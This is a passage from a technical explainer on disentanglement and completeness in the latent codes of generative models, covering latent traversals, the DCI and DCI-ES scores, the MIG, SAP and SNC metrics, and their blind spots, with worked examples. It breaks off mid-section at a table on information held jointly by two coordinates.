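# Disentanglement and completeness in generative latent spaces, and what their failures do to the search for attributes

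## Generators, latent coordinates and attributes

Disentanglement and completeness are properties that a generative model's latent space can have to varying degrees. A generative model is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that turns a list of numbers into an image, a sound or some other output. The list is the latent code, each number is a coordinate, and the latent space is the set of all codes that the model can turn into outputs. An attribute is a property of the output that a person can name or a classifier can detect, such as grey hair or a smile. Disentanglement is high when each coordinate encodes at most one attribute, and completeness is high when each attribute is encoded by a single coordinate. A model can have either property without the other, and the difference matters to anyone who changes coordinates one at a time to find out what a model has learned.

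### How generators come by a code

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, built the variational autoencoder from two networks trained together. The encoder maps an image to a mean and a spread for each coordinate, which define a distribution over plausible codes. The decoder maps a code drawn from that distribution back to an image. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises distributions that are far from a fixed prior, in the paper's example a normal distribution centred on zero and equally wide in every coordinate. To make a new image, one draws a code from the prior and decodes it.

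A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has no encoder. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which trains two networks. The generator turns random numbers, called the latent code, into images, and the discriminator outputs the probability that an image came from the training data rather than from the generator. Training adjusts the generator to increase the discriminator's error. Nothing in this procedure assigns a meaning to any individual number in the latent code.

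A diffusion model starts from a map of pure noise, as large as the image, and removes the noise in many small steps. The noise map could serve as a code for the image, but a poor one. In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) blended the noise maps of two portraits, and the pictures in between resembled neither person. Their diffusion autoencoder therefore adds an encoder that condenses the image into 512 numbers, which the denoising network receives at every step. According to *DiffSDA* (2025), a linear layer turns these numbers into factors that scale the network's internal features. When Preechakul and colleagues held the 512 numbers fixed and redrew the noise, only minor details changed, such as those in the hair and skin. A different set of 512 numbers gave a different person. An analyst looking for nameable attributes would therefore search the 512 numbers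 rather than the noise map.

### From a real image back to its code

A GAN maps codes to images and offers no way back, so at first an analyst can edit only pictures that the generator itself has made. Inversion fills the gap. Given a generator G and a real image x, it looks for the code

z* = arg min_z ℓ(G(z), x),

the code whose image lies closest to x by some measure of distance ℓ. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, survey the ways of doing this. One can train an encoder to guess the code in a single pass, which is fast but sometimes loses the identity of the person in the photograph. One can adjust the code by gradient descent until the two images match, which is more accurate and much slower. Hybrids start from an encoder's guess and refine it. None of the methods in the survey was both quick and accurate. Diffusion autoencoders avoid the dilemma, since their encoder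 is part of the model and the noise map takes up whatever detail the 512 numbers leave out.

Inversion can also show which attributes a generator has learned. In *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, Creswell and Bharath (2018) trained GANs on pictures of shoes and then reconstructed shoes from a test set. One pair of red shoes lost its laces in the reconstruction, so they concluded that the latent space did not distinguish shoes with laces from shoes without. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the search for z* is not guaranteed to find the best code, so gradient descent might have missed a code for laces. They also point out that several codes may yield the same image, and that an encoder trained to invert the generator may overfit, in which case its mistakes look like gaps in what the generator has learned.

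Other analysts use the generator to study a classifier, a network that sorts images into classes. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which presents the StylEx system, gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. A useful explanation of one of its decisions would be that larger pupils would have cut the probability of "cat" by 10 per cent. Producing such an explanation requires a copy of the photograph with larger pupils and everything else unchanged. An encoder converts the photograph to a code, the generator makes the altered copy from a changed version of that code, and the classifier scores both images. This also works for a classifier that estimates age from faces or one that looks for disease in retinal images. The method can only reveal attributes that the generator can draw. A GAN trained on retinal images in the ordinary way may not draw the signs of a particular disease,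 so StylEx includes the classifier in the generator's training.

### Changing one number

The basic technique is the traversal, in which researchers take a code, vary one coordinate, say from −3 to 3, while holding the rest fixed, and look at the resulting row of images. *IB-GAN* (2025) shows traversals of a GAN trained on celebrity photographs, in which six coordinates change head angle, skin tone, gender, smile, hair length and hair colour, respectively. On a synthetic collection of simple shapes, five of the model's ten coordinates controlled rotation, shape, size and the two directions of position. The other five changed nothing, and researchers call such coordinates dead. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) compares the ideal case to a panel of sliders that a user can set in any combination.

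Suppose a face generator has one slider for glasses and one for age. When an analyst moves the first slider, glasses appear on the face and a classifier's estimate of the person's age goes up. If the slider changed nothing except the glasses, the analyst can conclude that the classifier treats glasses as a sign of age. If the skin also wrinkled a little, the wrinkles may have raised the estimate. The analyst then tries every slider on a less familiar generator, one at a time, and never sees glasses. Unless glasses would have had a slider of their own, the analyst cannot conclude that this generator is unable to draw them. If two sliders must move together to produce glasses, this search has not tested for them.

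The method rests on two assumptions, which Eastwood and Williams (2018) named disentanglement and completeness in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. Disentanglement is the degree to which each coordinate captures at most one factor. A factor is an attribute whose true value the experimenters know because they varied it to make the data. Completeness is the degree to which a single coordinate captures each factor. They also defined informativeness, which is how accurately the factors can be predicted from the whole code, however the code arranges them. If the code holds no information about glasses, disentanglement and completeness cannot help.

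With three coordinates and the two attributes, the possibilities look like this:

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | age | glasses | nothing |
| Spread attribute | half of the change in age | glasses | the other half of the change in age |
| Mixed coordinate | age and glasses | nothing | nothing |
| Both failures | older, with glasses | older, without glasses | nothing |

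In the second row, disentanglement is perfect because no coordinate affects more than one attribute, but varying a single coordinate never takes a face from age twenty to eighty. Each age coordinate produces only half of that change, and an analyst may put the small change down to something else or miss it.

In the third row, coordinate 1 can carry age and glasses independently if its range is divided into four stretches: young without glasses, young with, old without, old with. The model can then draw all four kinds of face, whereas it could never draw a young person with glasses if the coordinate added glasses in step with age. Completeness is perfect because each attribute depends on only one coordinate. Disentanglement is poor because a traversal adds glasses, removes them when the face ages, and then adds them again.

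We should expect the last row when nothing in training favours a particular set of axes. We can write it as age = z₁ + z₂ and glasses = z₁ − z₂. Raising either coordinate alone changes both attributes. Raising both by the same amount ages the face and leaves the glasses unchanged, because their effects on the glasses cancel. The analyst can therefore still control one attribute alone, but only through a joint move, which is a change to several coordinates at once.

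Completeness can fail without disentanglement failing too only if the model has more coordinates than it needs. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Measuring Disentanglement*. If the code represents every factor and has exactly as many coordinates as factors, perfect disentanglement forces perfect completeness, because no coordinate is left over for a factor to spread onto. Perfect completeness does not force perfect disentanglement, because two factors can share one coordinate while another goes unused. When there are more coordinates than factors, a factor can spread across several coordinates without mixing with others. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, illustrate the independence of the two properties with sixteen small sample codes, each labelled with the properties it has. Six are disentangled but not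 complete, and two are complete but not disentangled.

Trained models show the first kind of failure too. Eastwood and Williams trained several models, each with ten coordinates, on computer-drawn pictures of a teapot that varied in five factors: two angles of view and three components of colour. By eye, every traversal seemed to produce a single type of change. But InfoGAN, a GAN whose training also rewards images from which the code can be recovered, used three coordinates for the horizontal angle of view, and the other models used more. The models were roughly disentangled, as the traversals suggested, but the traversals alone did not reveal that this one factor was spread over several coordinates.

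Mixing also occurs in generators of realistic faces. In *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs*, Jeong, Liu and Berger (2022) moved three faces along a "youth" direction, a fixed combination of coordinates meant to alter age. Little but age changed in the first face, but the smile also changed in the second, and a pair of glasses disappeared from the third as it became younger. A single coordinate may behave better or worse than this direction did, but either kind of traversal can mislead when tried on only one face. Here, the first face alone would have suggested a clean control for age.

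### Is completeness worth wanting?

Researchers agree more about disentanglement than about completeness. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) reports that all earlier approaches require each coordinate to encode no more than one factor, while its own definition allows a factor to occupy several coordinates. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019) also calls completeness a point of contention.

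The standard objection to completeness concerns angles. If one coordinate stores an object's orientation, 359 degrees and 1 degree lie at opposite ends of the scale although the two views are almost the same. Storing the sine and cosine of the angle on two coordinates keeps neighbouring views together. Ridgeway and Mozer conclude that completeness should not count as a defining feature, and add that a network is easier to train when it can store information redundantly. Carbonneau and colleagues agree, and observe that one number is unlikely to capture facial expression or a speaker's identity. The teapot results support the objection, since two of the three coordinates that InfoGAN used for the horizontal angle traced something close to a sine and a cosine.

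These are good reasons not to require completeness when another program will use the representation, since that program can read all the coordinates together. But for an analyst who moves one coordinate at a time, an attribute split across two coordinates is just as hard to find when the split has a good reason as when it is accidental.

### What different authors call these properties

Ridgeway and Mozer independently proposed much the same three criteria as Eastwood and Williams in the same year, but used different names. Both sets are still in use.

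| | At most one attribute per coordinate | One coordinate per attribute | Attributes recoverable from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastwood and Williams | disentanglement | completeness | informativeness |
| Ridgeway and Mozer; Carbonneau and colleagues | modularity | compactness | explicitness |
| Jeong and colleagues, citing Eastwood and Williams | distinctiveness | completeness | informativeness |

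The terms in the last column differ in meaning, because explicitness for Ridgeway and Mozer requires that a simple rule, such as a linear one, recover the attribute. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) introduces a similar property called restrictiveness, but distinguishes it from both modularity and compactness. *L-VAE* (2025) describes modularity as whether a change in one factor affects only a single coordinate, but that is completeness.

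"Disentanglement" is the most troublesome term. Fragemann, Ardizzone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications*, say it lacks a uniform definition. Many authors use it for the whole one-to-one ideal. Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, cite a definition in which each factor has a coordinate to itself, but also report the split into three properties. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) uses "attribute disentanglement" to cover two measures, one of whether a coordinate serves a single factor and another of whether a factor has a single dominant coordinate. A model described as highly disentangled may therefore have scored well on either property, and readers can tell which only by checking the measure used.

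## How disentanglement and completeness are scored

Eastwood and Williams needed more than traversals to find out how many coordinates the teapot models used for each factor, so they built an importance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate contributes to predicting each factor. They computed the disentanglement and completeness scores from this matrix. The method requires the true value of every factor for every image, which in practice mostly limits it to computer-drawn images.

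### From codes to an importance matrix

Suppose a trained model gives each image a code of L coordinates, and the images vary in K factors whose true values are known. For each factor, the experimenters train a probe, a small predictor that estimates the factor from the whole code. The importance matrix R has one row per coordinate and one column per factor, and the entry R_ij is the importance of coordinate i to the probe for factor j.

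Eastwood and Williams tried two kinds of probe, a lasso and a random forest, and measured importance differently for each. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the size of its weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful coordinates to zero. After rescaling all coordinates and factors to the same mean and variance, they took the absolute value of each weight as R_ij. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the images by comparing one coordinate with a threshold. Here R_ij is the share of splits in the forest for factor j that use coordinate i. The lasso can recover a factor only if it is a weighted sum of coordinates, whereas a forest can also fit curves and steps. Eastwood and Williams chose the penalty strength and tree depth by the error on held-out images.

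### The scores

Disentanglement is a property of the rows. To score coordinate i, we divide its row by the row's total, which gives the share of its importance that goes to each factor:

P_ij = R_ij / (R_i1 + … + R_iK).

The entropy of these shares measures how even they are:

H_K(P_i) = −Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij.

Because the logarithm has base K, the entropy is 0 when one factor has the whole share and 1 when all K factors have equal shares. The coordinate's score is

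D_i = 1 − H_K(P_i).

The overall score D is an average of the D_i, each weighted by its coordinate's row total divided by the total of the whole matrix. A dead coordinate therefore has almost no effect on D. In a plain average, its score, which is mostly noise, would count as much as any other.

Completeness applies the same recipe to the columns. We divide column j by its total to get the share P̃_ij of each coordinate in predicting factor j, and take

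C_j = 1 − H_L(P̃_j),

this time with logarithms to base L, because there are L coordinates over which the factor could spread. Eastwood and Williams averaged the C_j with equal weights. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, instead weight each factor by its column total, as does *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026). The two versions agree if every column of R sums to one, which Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, made part of the definition.

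Dang-Nhu (2021), in *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*, interprets R as a probability distribution, which makes the formulas easier to remember. When the matrix is scaled so that all its entries sum to one, each entry is the probability of drawing a particular pair of one coordinate and one factor. Disentanglement is one minus the uncertainty about the factor that remains when we know the coordinate. Completeness is one minus the uncertainty about the coordinate that remains when we know the factor. No separate weights are needed, because important coordinates are drawn more often.

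Informativeness is based on the probes' prediction error, not on R. Eastwood and Williams measure this error on test images and divide it by the factor's standard deviation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. Lower is better, which is confusing because higher is better for the other two scores, and Eastwood and colleagues later reversed the scale. People often call the three scores DCI, after the initials of disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.

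### Three cases worked by hand

Take two factors, age and glasses. The table gives the importance matrix for three different codes, with every column summing to one.

| | Spread: age | Spread: glasses | Shared: age | Shared: glasses | Rotated: age | Rotated: glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coordinate 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coordinate 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | none | none |
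| Coordinate 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | none | none |

In the spread code, each factor has two coordinates to itself. Every row has a single non-zero entry, so every D_i is 1 and D = 1. The age column has shares 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so its entropy is log₄ 2 = 0.5. The glasses column has the same entropy, so C = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

In the shared code, the first coordinate carries both factors and the others are dead. The first row has shares 0.5 and 0.5, with entropy log₂ 2 = 1, so D₁ = 0. The dead rows' shares are undefined (zero divided by zero), but these rows have zero weight and drop out, so D = 0. Each column has a single non-zero entry, so C = 1. If the coordinate's range alternates between faces with and without glasses, as in the earlier example, a lasso would not produce this matrix, but a random forest could.

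The rotated code has only two coordinates. It is the earlier mixture of age and glasses, scaled so that it turns the two factors by 45 degrees:

age = (c₁ + c₂)/√2, glasses = (c₁ − c₂)/√2.

All four weights have the same absolute value, so every row and column is evenly split and D = C = 0, the lowest possible scores. A linear probe still recovers both factors without error, so informativeness is perfect. The low scores are due entirely to the choice of axes.

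Adding two unused coordinates to the rotated code changes each column to 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Completeness rises from 0 to 0.5, although each factor still depends on the same two coordinates. So a completeness score means little unless we know how many coordinates the code has.

### Turning a score into a number of coordinates

We can undo the dependence on length by converting the score into a count. Suppose a factor's importance is split evenly over n of the L coordinates. The entropy of its column is then log_L n, and

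C_j = 1 − log_L n, so n = L^(1 − C_j).

For the spread code, this gives 4^0.5 = 2 coordinates per factor, as expected. The same steps along a row show that if a coordinate is equally important for m factors, then D_i = 1 − log_K m, so m = K^(1 − D_i). For the shared code, this gives 2^1 = 2 factors on its one live coordinate.

The importances in a real column are seldom equal, so the formula gives an effective number, which is how many equally important coordinates would produce the same score. If one coordinate has 90 per cent of a factor's importance and two others have 5 per cent each, the effective number is about 1.5. This number measures how concentrated the importance is, and all three coordinates still contribute to the prediction. Putting the overall score C into the formula gives the geometric mean of the factors' effective numbers, which can be low even if one factor is spread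 over many coordinates, as long as several others are compact.

The next table shows how many coordinates a given completeness score corresponds to in codes of different lengths. The diffusion autoencoder's code has length L = 512.

| Completeness | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 512 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 23 | 100 |
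| 0.25 | 5.6 | 32 | 108 | 1,000 |

The meaning of a completeness score depends on how many coordinates the code has. A score of 0.75 is fairly good for a code of ten coordinates, where it means that a typical factor takes up fewer than two, but in a code of ten thousand it means that a typical factor takes up ten. Similarly, a factor split evenly over two coordinates scores 0 when there are only two, 0.70 when there are ten and 0.89 when there are 512. Dang-Nhu does the same calculation for a model that divides its code into six slots, one for each object in a scene. An object spread evenly over two slots scores 1 − log₆ 2, or 0.61, though the paper mistakenly prints 57 per cent.

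Disentanglement depends in the same way on the number of factors. A coordinate that encodes two factors equally scores 0 if the experimenters recorded only those two and 0.57 if they recorded five. Recording more factors therefore raises the score of the same mixed coordinate, provided that the coordinate encodes none of the added factors.

### The teapot experiment

Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 colour images of the teapot, each 64 by 64 pixels. They drew each of the five factors independently and uniformly, and kept the shape and lighting fixed. They set aside every image of a reddish teapot seen from well above, to test the probes later on a combination that neither the probes nor the models had been trained on. That left 142,927 images for training and 17,854 each for validation and testing.

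They compared four models, each with ten coordinates: principal component analysis (PCA), a variational autoencoder (VAE), a β-VAE and InfoGAN. PCA is a classical linear method that finds the perpendicular directions along which the pixels vary most. A β-VAE is a VAE that multiplies the penalty for departing from the prior by a factor β, here 6, with the aim of getting cleaner coordinates. They chose this value, and the corresponding setting for InfoGAN, partly by looking at traversals. The last two columns of the table convert the scores into effective numbers, using L = 10 and K = 5.

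| Probe and model | Disentanglement | Completeness | Error | Factors per coordinate | Coordinates per factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso: PCA | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Lasso: VAE | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Lasso: β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Lasso: InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Forest: PCA | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Forest: VAE | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
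| Forest: β-VAE | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Forest: InfoGAN | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

With either probe, PCA ranks last on every measure and InfoGAN ranks first in disentanglement and completeness. With the random forest, though, InfoGAN's lead over the β-VAE in disentanglement is too small to mean much. The completeness scores would be higher without the horizontal angle, which nearly every model spreads more widely across its latent variables than any other factor.

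The upper and lower halves of the table use the same codes and differ only in the probe. Switching from the linear probe to the forest raised the VAE's disentanglement from 0.67 to 0.86 and cut its error to a quarter. The VAE's code held the information in a nonlinear form that the linear probe could not use. Eastwood and Williams conclude that the forest's error is probably the better measure of informativeness. By that measure the VAE beats InfoGAN, even though InfoGAN's code has the tidiest coordinates.

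InfoGAN's code was not the best on unseen combinations either. When the forests predicted the factors of the reddish teapots from above, its error rose from 0.13 to 0.31, while the VAE's rose only from 0.09 to 0.15. One experiment with one held-out region is weak evidence, but it goes against the common hope that separate coordinates make familiar factors easy to recombine.

Later work has found the choice of probe just as important. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), a thesis that scores models of motion perception, reports that the strength of the lasso penalty alone strongly affected the scores. Its author switched to ordinary linear regression and measured a coordinate's importance by shuffling its values across samples and recording how much the prediction worsened. In an extreme case from Eastwood and colleagues, raw photograph pixels, treated as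 a code, scored 0.84 for disentanglement with random forests and 0.22 with small neural networks. Two published scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same probe and the same measure of importance.

### Explicitness and size

D, C and I can miss how hard it is to recover the factors from a code. The rotated code scores zero for disentanglement and completeness, and so does a code that scrambles the factors evenly over all coordinates in such a complicated way that only a very powerful probe could recover them. If the probe is powerful enough, informativeness does not distinguish the two codes either. Eastwood and colleagues added a score for this difference, explicitness (E), and another for the length of the code, size (S). The extended set is called DCI-ES.

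Explicitness measures how powerful a probe must be to get the information out. For each factor, the experimenters train a series of probes of increasing capacity, for example forests whose trees may be 1 level deep, then 2, and so on up to 32. They plot the error on test data against capacity, and take the area between this curve and the lowest error that the code ever reaches. If the simplest probe already does as well as any, the area is zero. The score is

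E = 1 − area / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)],

where κ_min and κ_max are the smallest and largest capacities, ℓ_base is the error of a trivial guess such as the average, and ℓ_best is the lowest error possible, usually zero. The denominator is the area of the triangle under a straight line from ℓ_base down to ℓ_best. A code whose error falls along that line has E = 0, and a code from which the simplest probe gets everything has E = 1.

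To test the idea, they mixed the true factors almost evenly over all coordinates, which is similar to the 45-degree rotation but in more dimensions. The factors came from MPI3D-Real, a set of about a million photographs of a robot arm with seven known factors. With neural networks as probes, the mixed code had D = 0.13 and C = 0.22, but I and E were both 1.0. With forests as probes, E fell to 0.72, because a tree compares one coordinate at a time with a threshold and needs many splits to approximate a rule that depends on a sum. How easy a code is to use therefore depends on the user. A linear probe can easily undo this mixture, but a user who can handle only one coordinate at a time will find it hard to use.

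Size is S = K / L, the number of factors divided by the number of coordinates. Eastwood and colleagues added it because longer codes tend to do better on the other two measures. They trained ordinary autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, with codes of various lengths on the robot-arm photographs. With five coordinates, fewer than the number of factors, informativeness was 0.75. With ten, informativeness was 0.99 and explicitness was 0.72. Explicitness reached 0.93 with 500 coordinates, partly because a linear probe on a longer code has more weights to adjust. Readers can also use the size to recover L and convert completeness into a number of coordinates.

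The same paper proves what perfect scores imply. If D = C = 1 and the code has exactly as many coordinates as there are factors, then R is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in every row and every column and zeros elsewhere. The argument goes as follows:

1. No C_j can exceed 1, so their average is 1 only if every C_j is 1. Each column then has entropy zero and exactly one non-zero entry. Since columns sum to one, that entry is 1.
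2. In the same way, D = 1 forces every row with any weight to have exactly one non-zero entry.
3. The K columns contribute K non-zero entries, and no row can hold two of them. They must therefore occupy K different rows, and when L = K these are all the rows there are.

If the code is longer, the same steps give a permutation matrix with extra rows of zeros for the dead coordinates.

A perfect R describes only what the probes use, so conclusions about the code itself require further conditions. If informativeness is also perfect and the probes are linear, each coordinate equals one factor, apart from order and sign, once both are rescaled to the same mean and variance. With non-linear probes, each coordinate is an invertible function of one factor, so it may stretch or bend the factor's scale. The non-linear result requires an importance measure that is zero only when the probe does not use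 the coordinate. Measures based on average performance can violate this condition, because a coordinate that helps on some images and hurts on others may score zero.

Of the four quality scores, explicitness best predicted how useful a code is to another program. Eastwood and colleagues trained simple predictors to perform fourteen artificial tasks using thirty representations of the robot-arm photographs. When the predictors were linear, their average performance correlated 0.96 with explicitness and only 0.15 with disentanglement. When they were shallow forests, which work coordinate by coordinate, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.80. Separate coordinates therefore matter much more to a program that works coordinate by coordinate than to one that can combine them freely.

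### The scores in current research

Separate scores are useful when a training method changes one property and not another. On the robot-arm photographs, with neural networks as probes, Eastwood and colleagues found that replacing a VAE with a β-VAE raised disentanglement from 0.15 to 0.46 and completeness from 0.14 to 0.41, while informativeness fell slightly, from 0.99 to 0.96. With ten coordinates, the rise in completeness means that a typical factor is spread over about four coordinates instead of about seven. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same pattern on dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes. The β-VAE scored highest on disentanglement (0.305) and completeness (0.365), and the plain VAE scored almost as high on informativeness. The paper concludes that the heavier penalty mainly rearranges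 information the code would contain anyway. On the teapots, the same change of model had made almost no difference, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the data.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) trains a relative of diffusion models with codes of 10, 20 and 30 components, always more than the number of factors. As the number of components grew, completeness fell on two datasets and rose on a third. A longer code raises the completeness score if each factor stays spread over the same effective number of components, so that number must have grown on the two datasets where the score fell. The rise on the third dataset is ambiguous, since extra components that do nothing could have produced it. The paper warns that the scores do not establish whether individual components are inactive or redundant.

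*Temporal Fusion Nexus* (2026) applies all three scores to a model that combines clinical notes and measurements from kidney-transplant patients, using clinical variables as the factors. *Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) includes the scores in a general tool for examining biomedical codes. The tool fills the importance matrix using the mutual information between each coordinate and each factor, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This is quick and avoids having to choose a probe, but it judges each coordinate separately, so it can miss information that appears only when two coordinates are read together.

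Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, also applied the extended scores to language models, using sparse autoencoders. These networks re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The autoencoders scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low on completeness.

DCI is rarely used in two neighbouring fields that try to recover true factors with mathematical guarantees. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from these fields, dated 2020 to 2025, and found only two that used it. The most common score, used in 25 papers, was the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each factor with one coordinate and averages the pairs' correlations. The review also found conditions under which each of the common scores is misleading.

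Researchers who do use the framework often report only part of it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDLAM*, present a model that learns a code for robot actions from video. They trained gradient-boosted trees, a relative of random forests, to predict seven factors, six for the movement of the robot's hand and one for its gripper. Their table gives a "DCI" of 0.88, against 0.49 to 0.60 for five earlier models, but their formula measures only disentanglement. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) also uses the label for disentanglement alone, and says so. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* likewise takes only the disentanglement part. The spread code in the worked example would score a perfect 1 on such a measure, so these scores don't show whether a one-coordinate search would find a whole factor or only part of it.

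## What the scores miss

A code can score well even when an analyst cannot find the attributes by moving one coordinate at a time. Some scores let the same coordinate count for two different factors. Others test each coordinate separately and miss information that several coordinates hold only jointly. Both faults are easiest to see in two scores that are simpler than DCI and still in common use. *Decafs* (2026), for instance, reports both scores alongside DCI.

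### Scores that measure a gap

The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two coordinates that are most informative about a factor. Let I(z_i; y_k) be the mutual information between coordinate i and factor k, and let H(y_k) be the factor's entropy, which is all the uncertainty there is to remove. If a and b are the coordinates with the highest and second-highest mutual information, then

MIG_k = [I(z_a; y_k) − I(z_b; y_k)] / H(y_k),

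and the overall score is the average over the factors. It reaches 1 when one coordinate determines each factor and no other coordinate is informative about it. The separated attribute predictability score (SAP) takes the same kind of gap in predictive accuracy. For a continuous factor, the accuracy is the share of variance that a straight-line regression on a single coordinate explains. For a categorical factor, it is the accuracy of a classifier that sees a single coordinate.

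Both scores measure completeness, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If one coordinate carries both age and glasses and the others carry nothing, MIG is a perfect 1, although disentanglement is 0. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, proposed a correction called JEMMIG, which adds the joint entropy of the factor and its best coordinate:

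JEMMIG_k = H(z_a, y_k) − I(z_a; y_k) + I(z_b; y_k).

A lower score is better here. Suppose that age (young or old) and glasses (on or off) each carry one bit. A coordinate that encodes only glasses scores 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A coordinate with four values, one for each combination, scores 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, so the extra factor now worsens the score.

A gap also leaves out every coordinate after the second. When Carbonneau and colleagues stored each factor as two exact copies, and then as four, MIG and SAP were 0 both times. When they stored angles as a sine and a cosine, MIG was again 0 because the two coordinates are equally informative, but SAP was 0.6 because it fits straight lines. As an angle goes from 0 to 360 degrees, its sine is positive in the first half and negative in the second, so a line fitted to the sine explains 6/π², or 61 per cent, of the angle's variance, while a line fitted to the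 cosine explains none.

A gap near zero can also mean that the code does not contain the factor. According to *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026), MIG and SAP both become degenerate as the code stops carrying information about the image. An analyst therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether to try moving several latent coordinates together or give up.

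### Two factors matched to one coordinate

MIG and SAP choose the best coordinate for each factor separately, and nothing prevents them from choosing the same one twice. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, illustrate this with a dataset of blue and yellow squares and circles, all equally common. The first coordinate of the code takes these values:

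| | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Square | always 0 | 0 or 1, equally often |
| Circle | 0 or 1, equally often | always 1 |

If we guess "blue" whenever the first coordinate is 0 and "yellow" whenever it is 1, we are right 75 per cent of the time. We are also right 75 per cent of the time if we guess "square" for 0 and "circle" for 1. The second coordinate is pure noise, so the first is the best match for both colour and shape.

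Suppose another model has the same first coordinate, but its second coordinate predicts shape with 70 per cent accuracy. This model is closer to the one-to-one ideal, because it would only have to remove shape from the first coordinate, while the original model would also have to learn shape on the second. Yet its MIG and SAP scores are both lower. The table adds disentanglement and completeness, computed with mutual information as the measure of importance.

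| Score | Second coordinate is noise | Second coordinate predicts shape |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SAP | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Disentanglement | 0 | 0.24 |
| Completeness | 1 | 0.52 |
| Single-neuron classification | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Mahon and colleagues count the lower scores as errors, and note that the average of disentanglement and completeness also falls. Their complaint is fair for a score meant to measure closeness to the one-to-one ideal. But disentanglement should rise here, as it does, and completeness scores should fall, because shape now depends on two coordinates instead of one.

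Their remedy is to match all the factors at once. Among all the ways of giving each factor a coordinate of its own, they pick the one with the largest total mutual information, which a standard method, the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm, finds quickly. The last row of the table uses this matching. Single-neuron classification (SNC) predicts each factor from its own coordinate alone and corrects the accuracy for chance:

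SNC = max(0, (a − r) / (1 − r)),

where a is the accuracy and r the accuracy expected from guessing. In the first model, colour gets the informative coordinate and scores (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5, while shape is left with the noise and scores 0. In the second, shape scores 0.4.

The problem also arises in trained models. Mahon and colleagues examined a β-TCVAE, which is a VAE with an extra penalty on dependence between coordinates. It was trained on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-drawn scenes with one object each. Object size and object colour had the same best coordinate. One-to-one matching kept colour on that coordinate and assigned size to another.

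One-to-one matching can also introduce errors. The mean correlation coefficient, the usual score in the neighbouring fields described earlier, pairs factors with coordinates in this way. Joshi and colleagues tested it on codes with known properties. When the factors were strongly correlated, a thoroughly mixed code scored up to 0.97. A code that kept only one of ten factors scored 1, because the score counts only the matched pairs. Pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples, since some coordinates will correlate with a factor by chance. SNC avoids the error of ignoring lost factors, because it averages over all the factors and each lost one lowers the average.

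### Information that only a pair of coordinates holds

Suppose that two coordinates are each 0 or 1 at random, and that a face has glasses when they differ:

| Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

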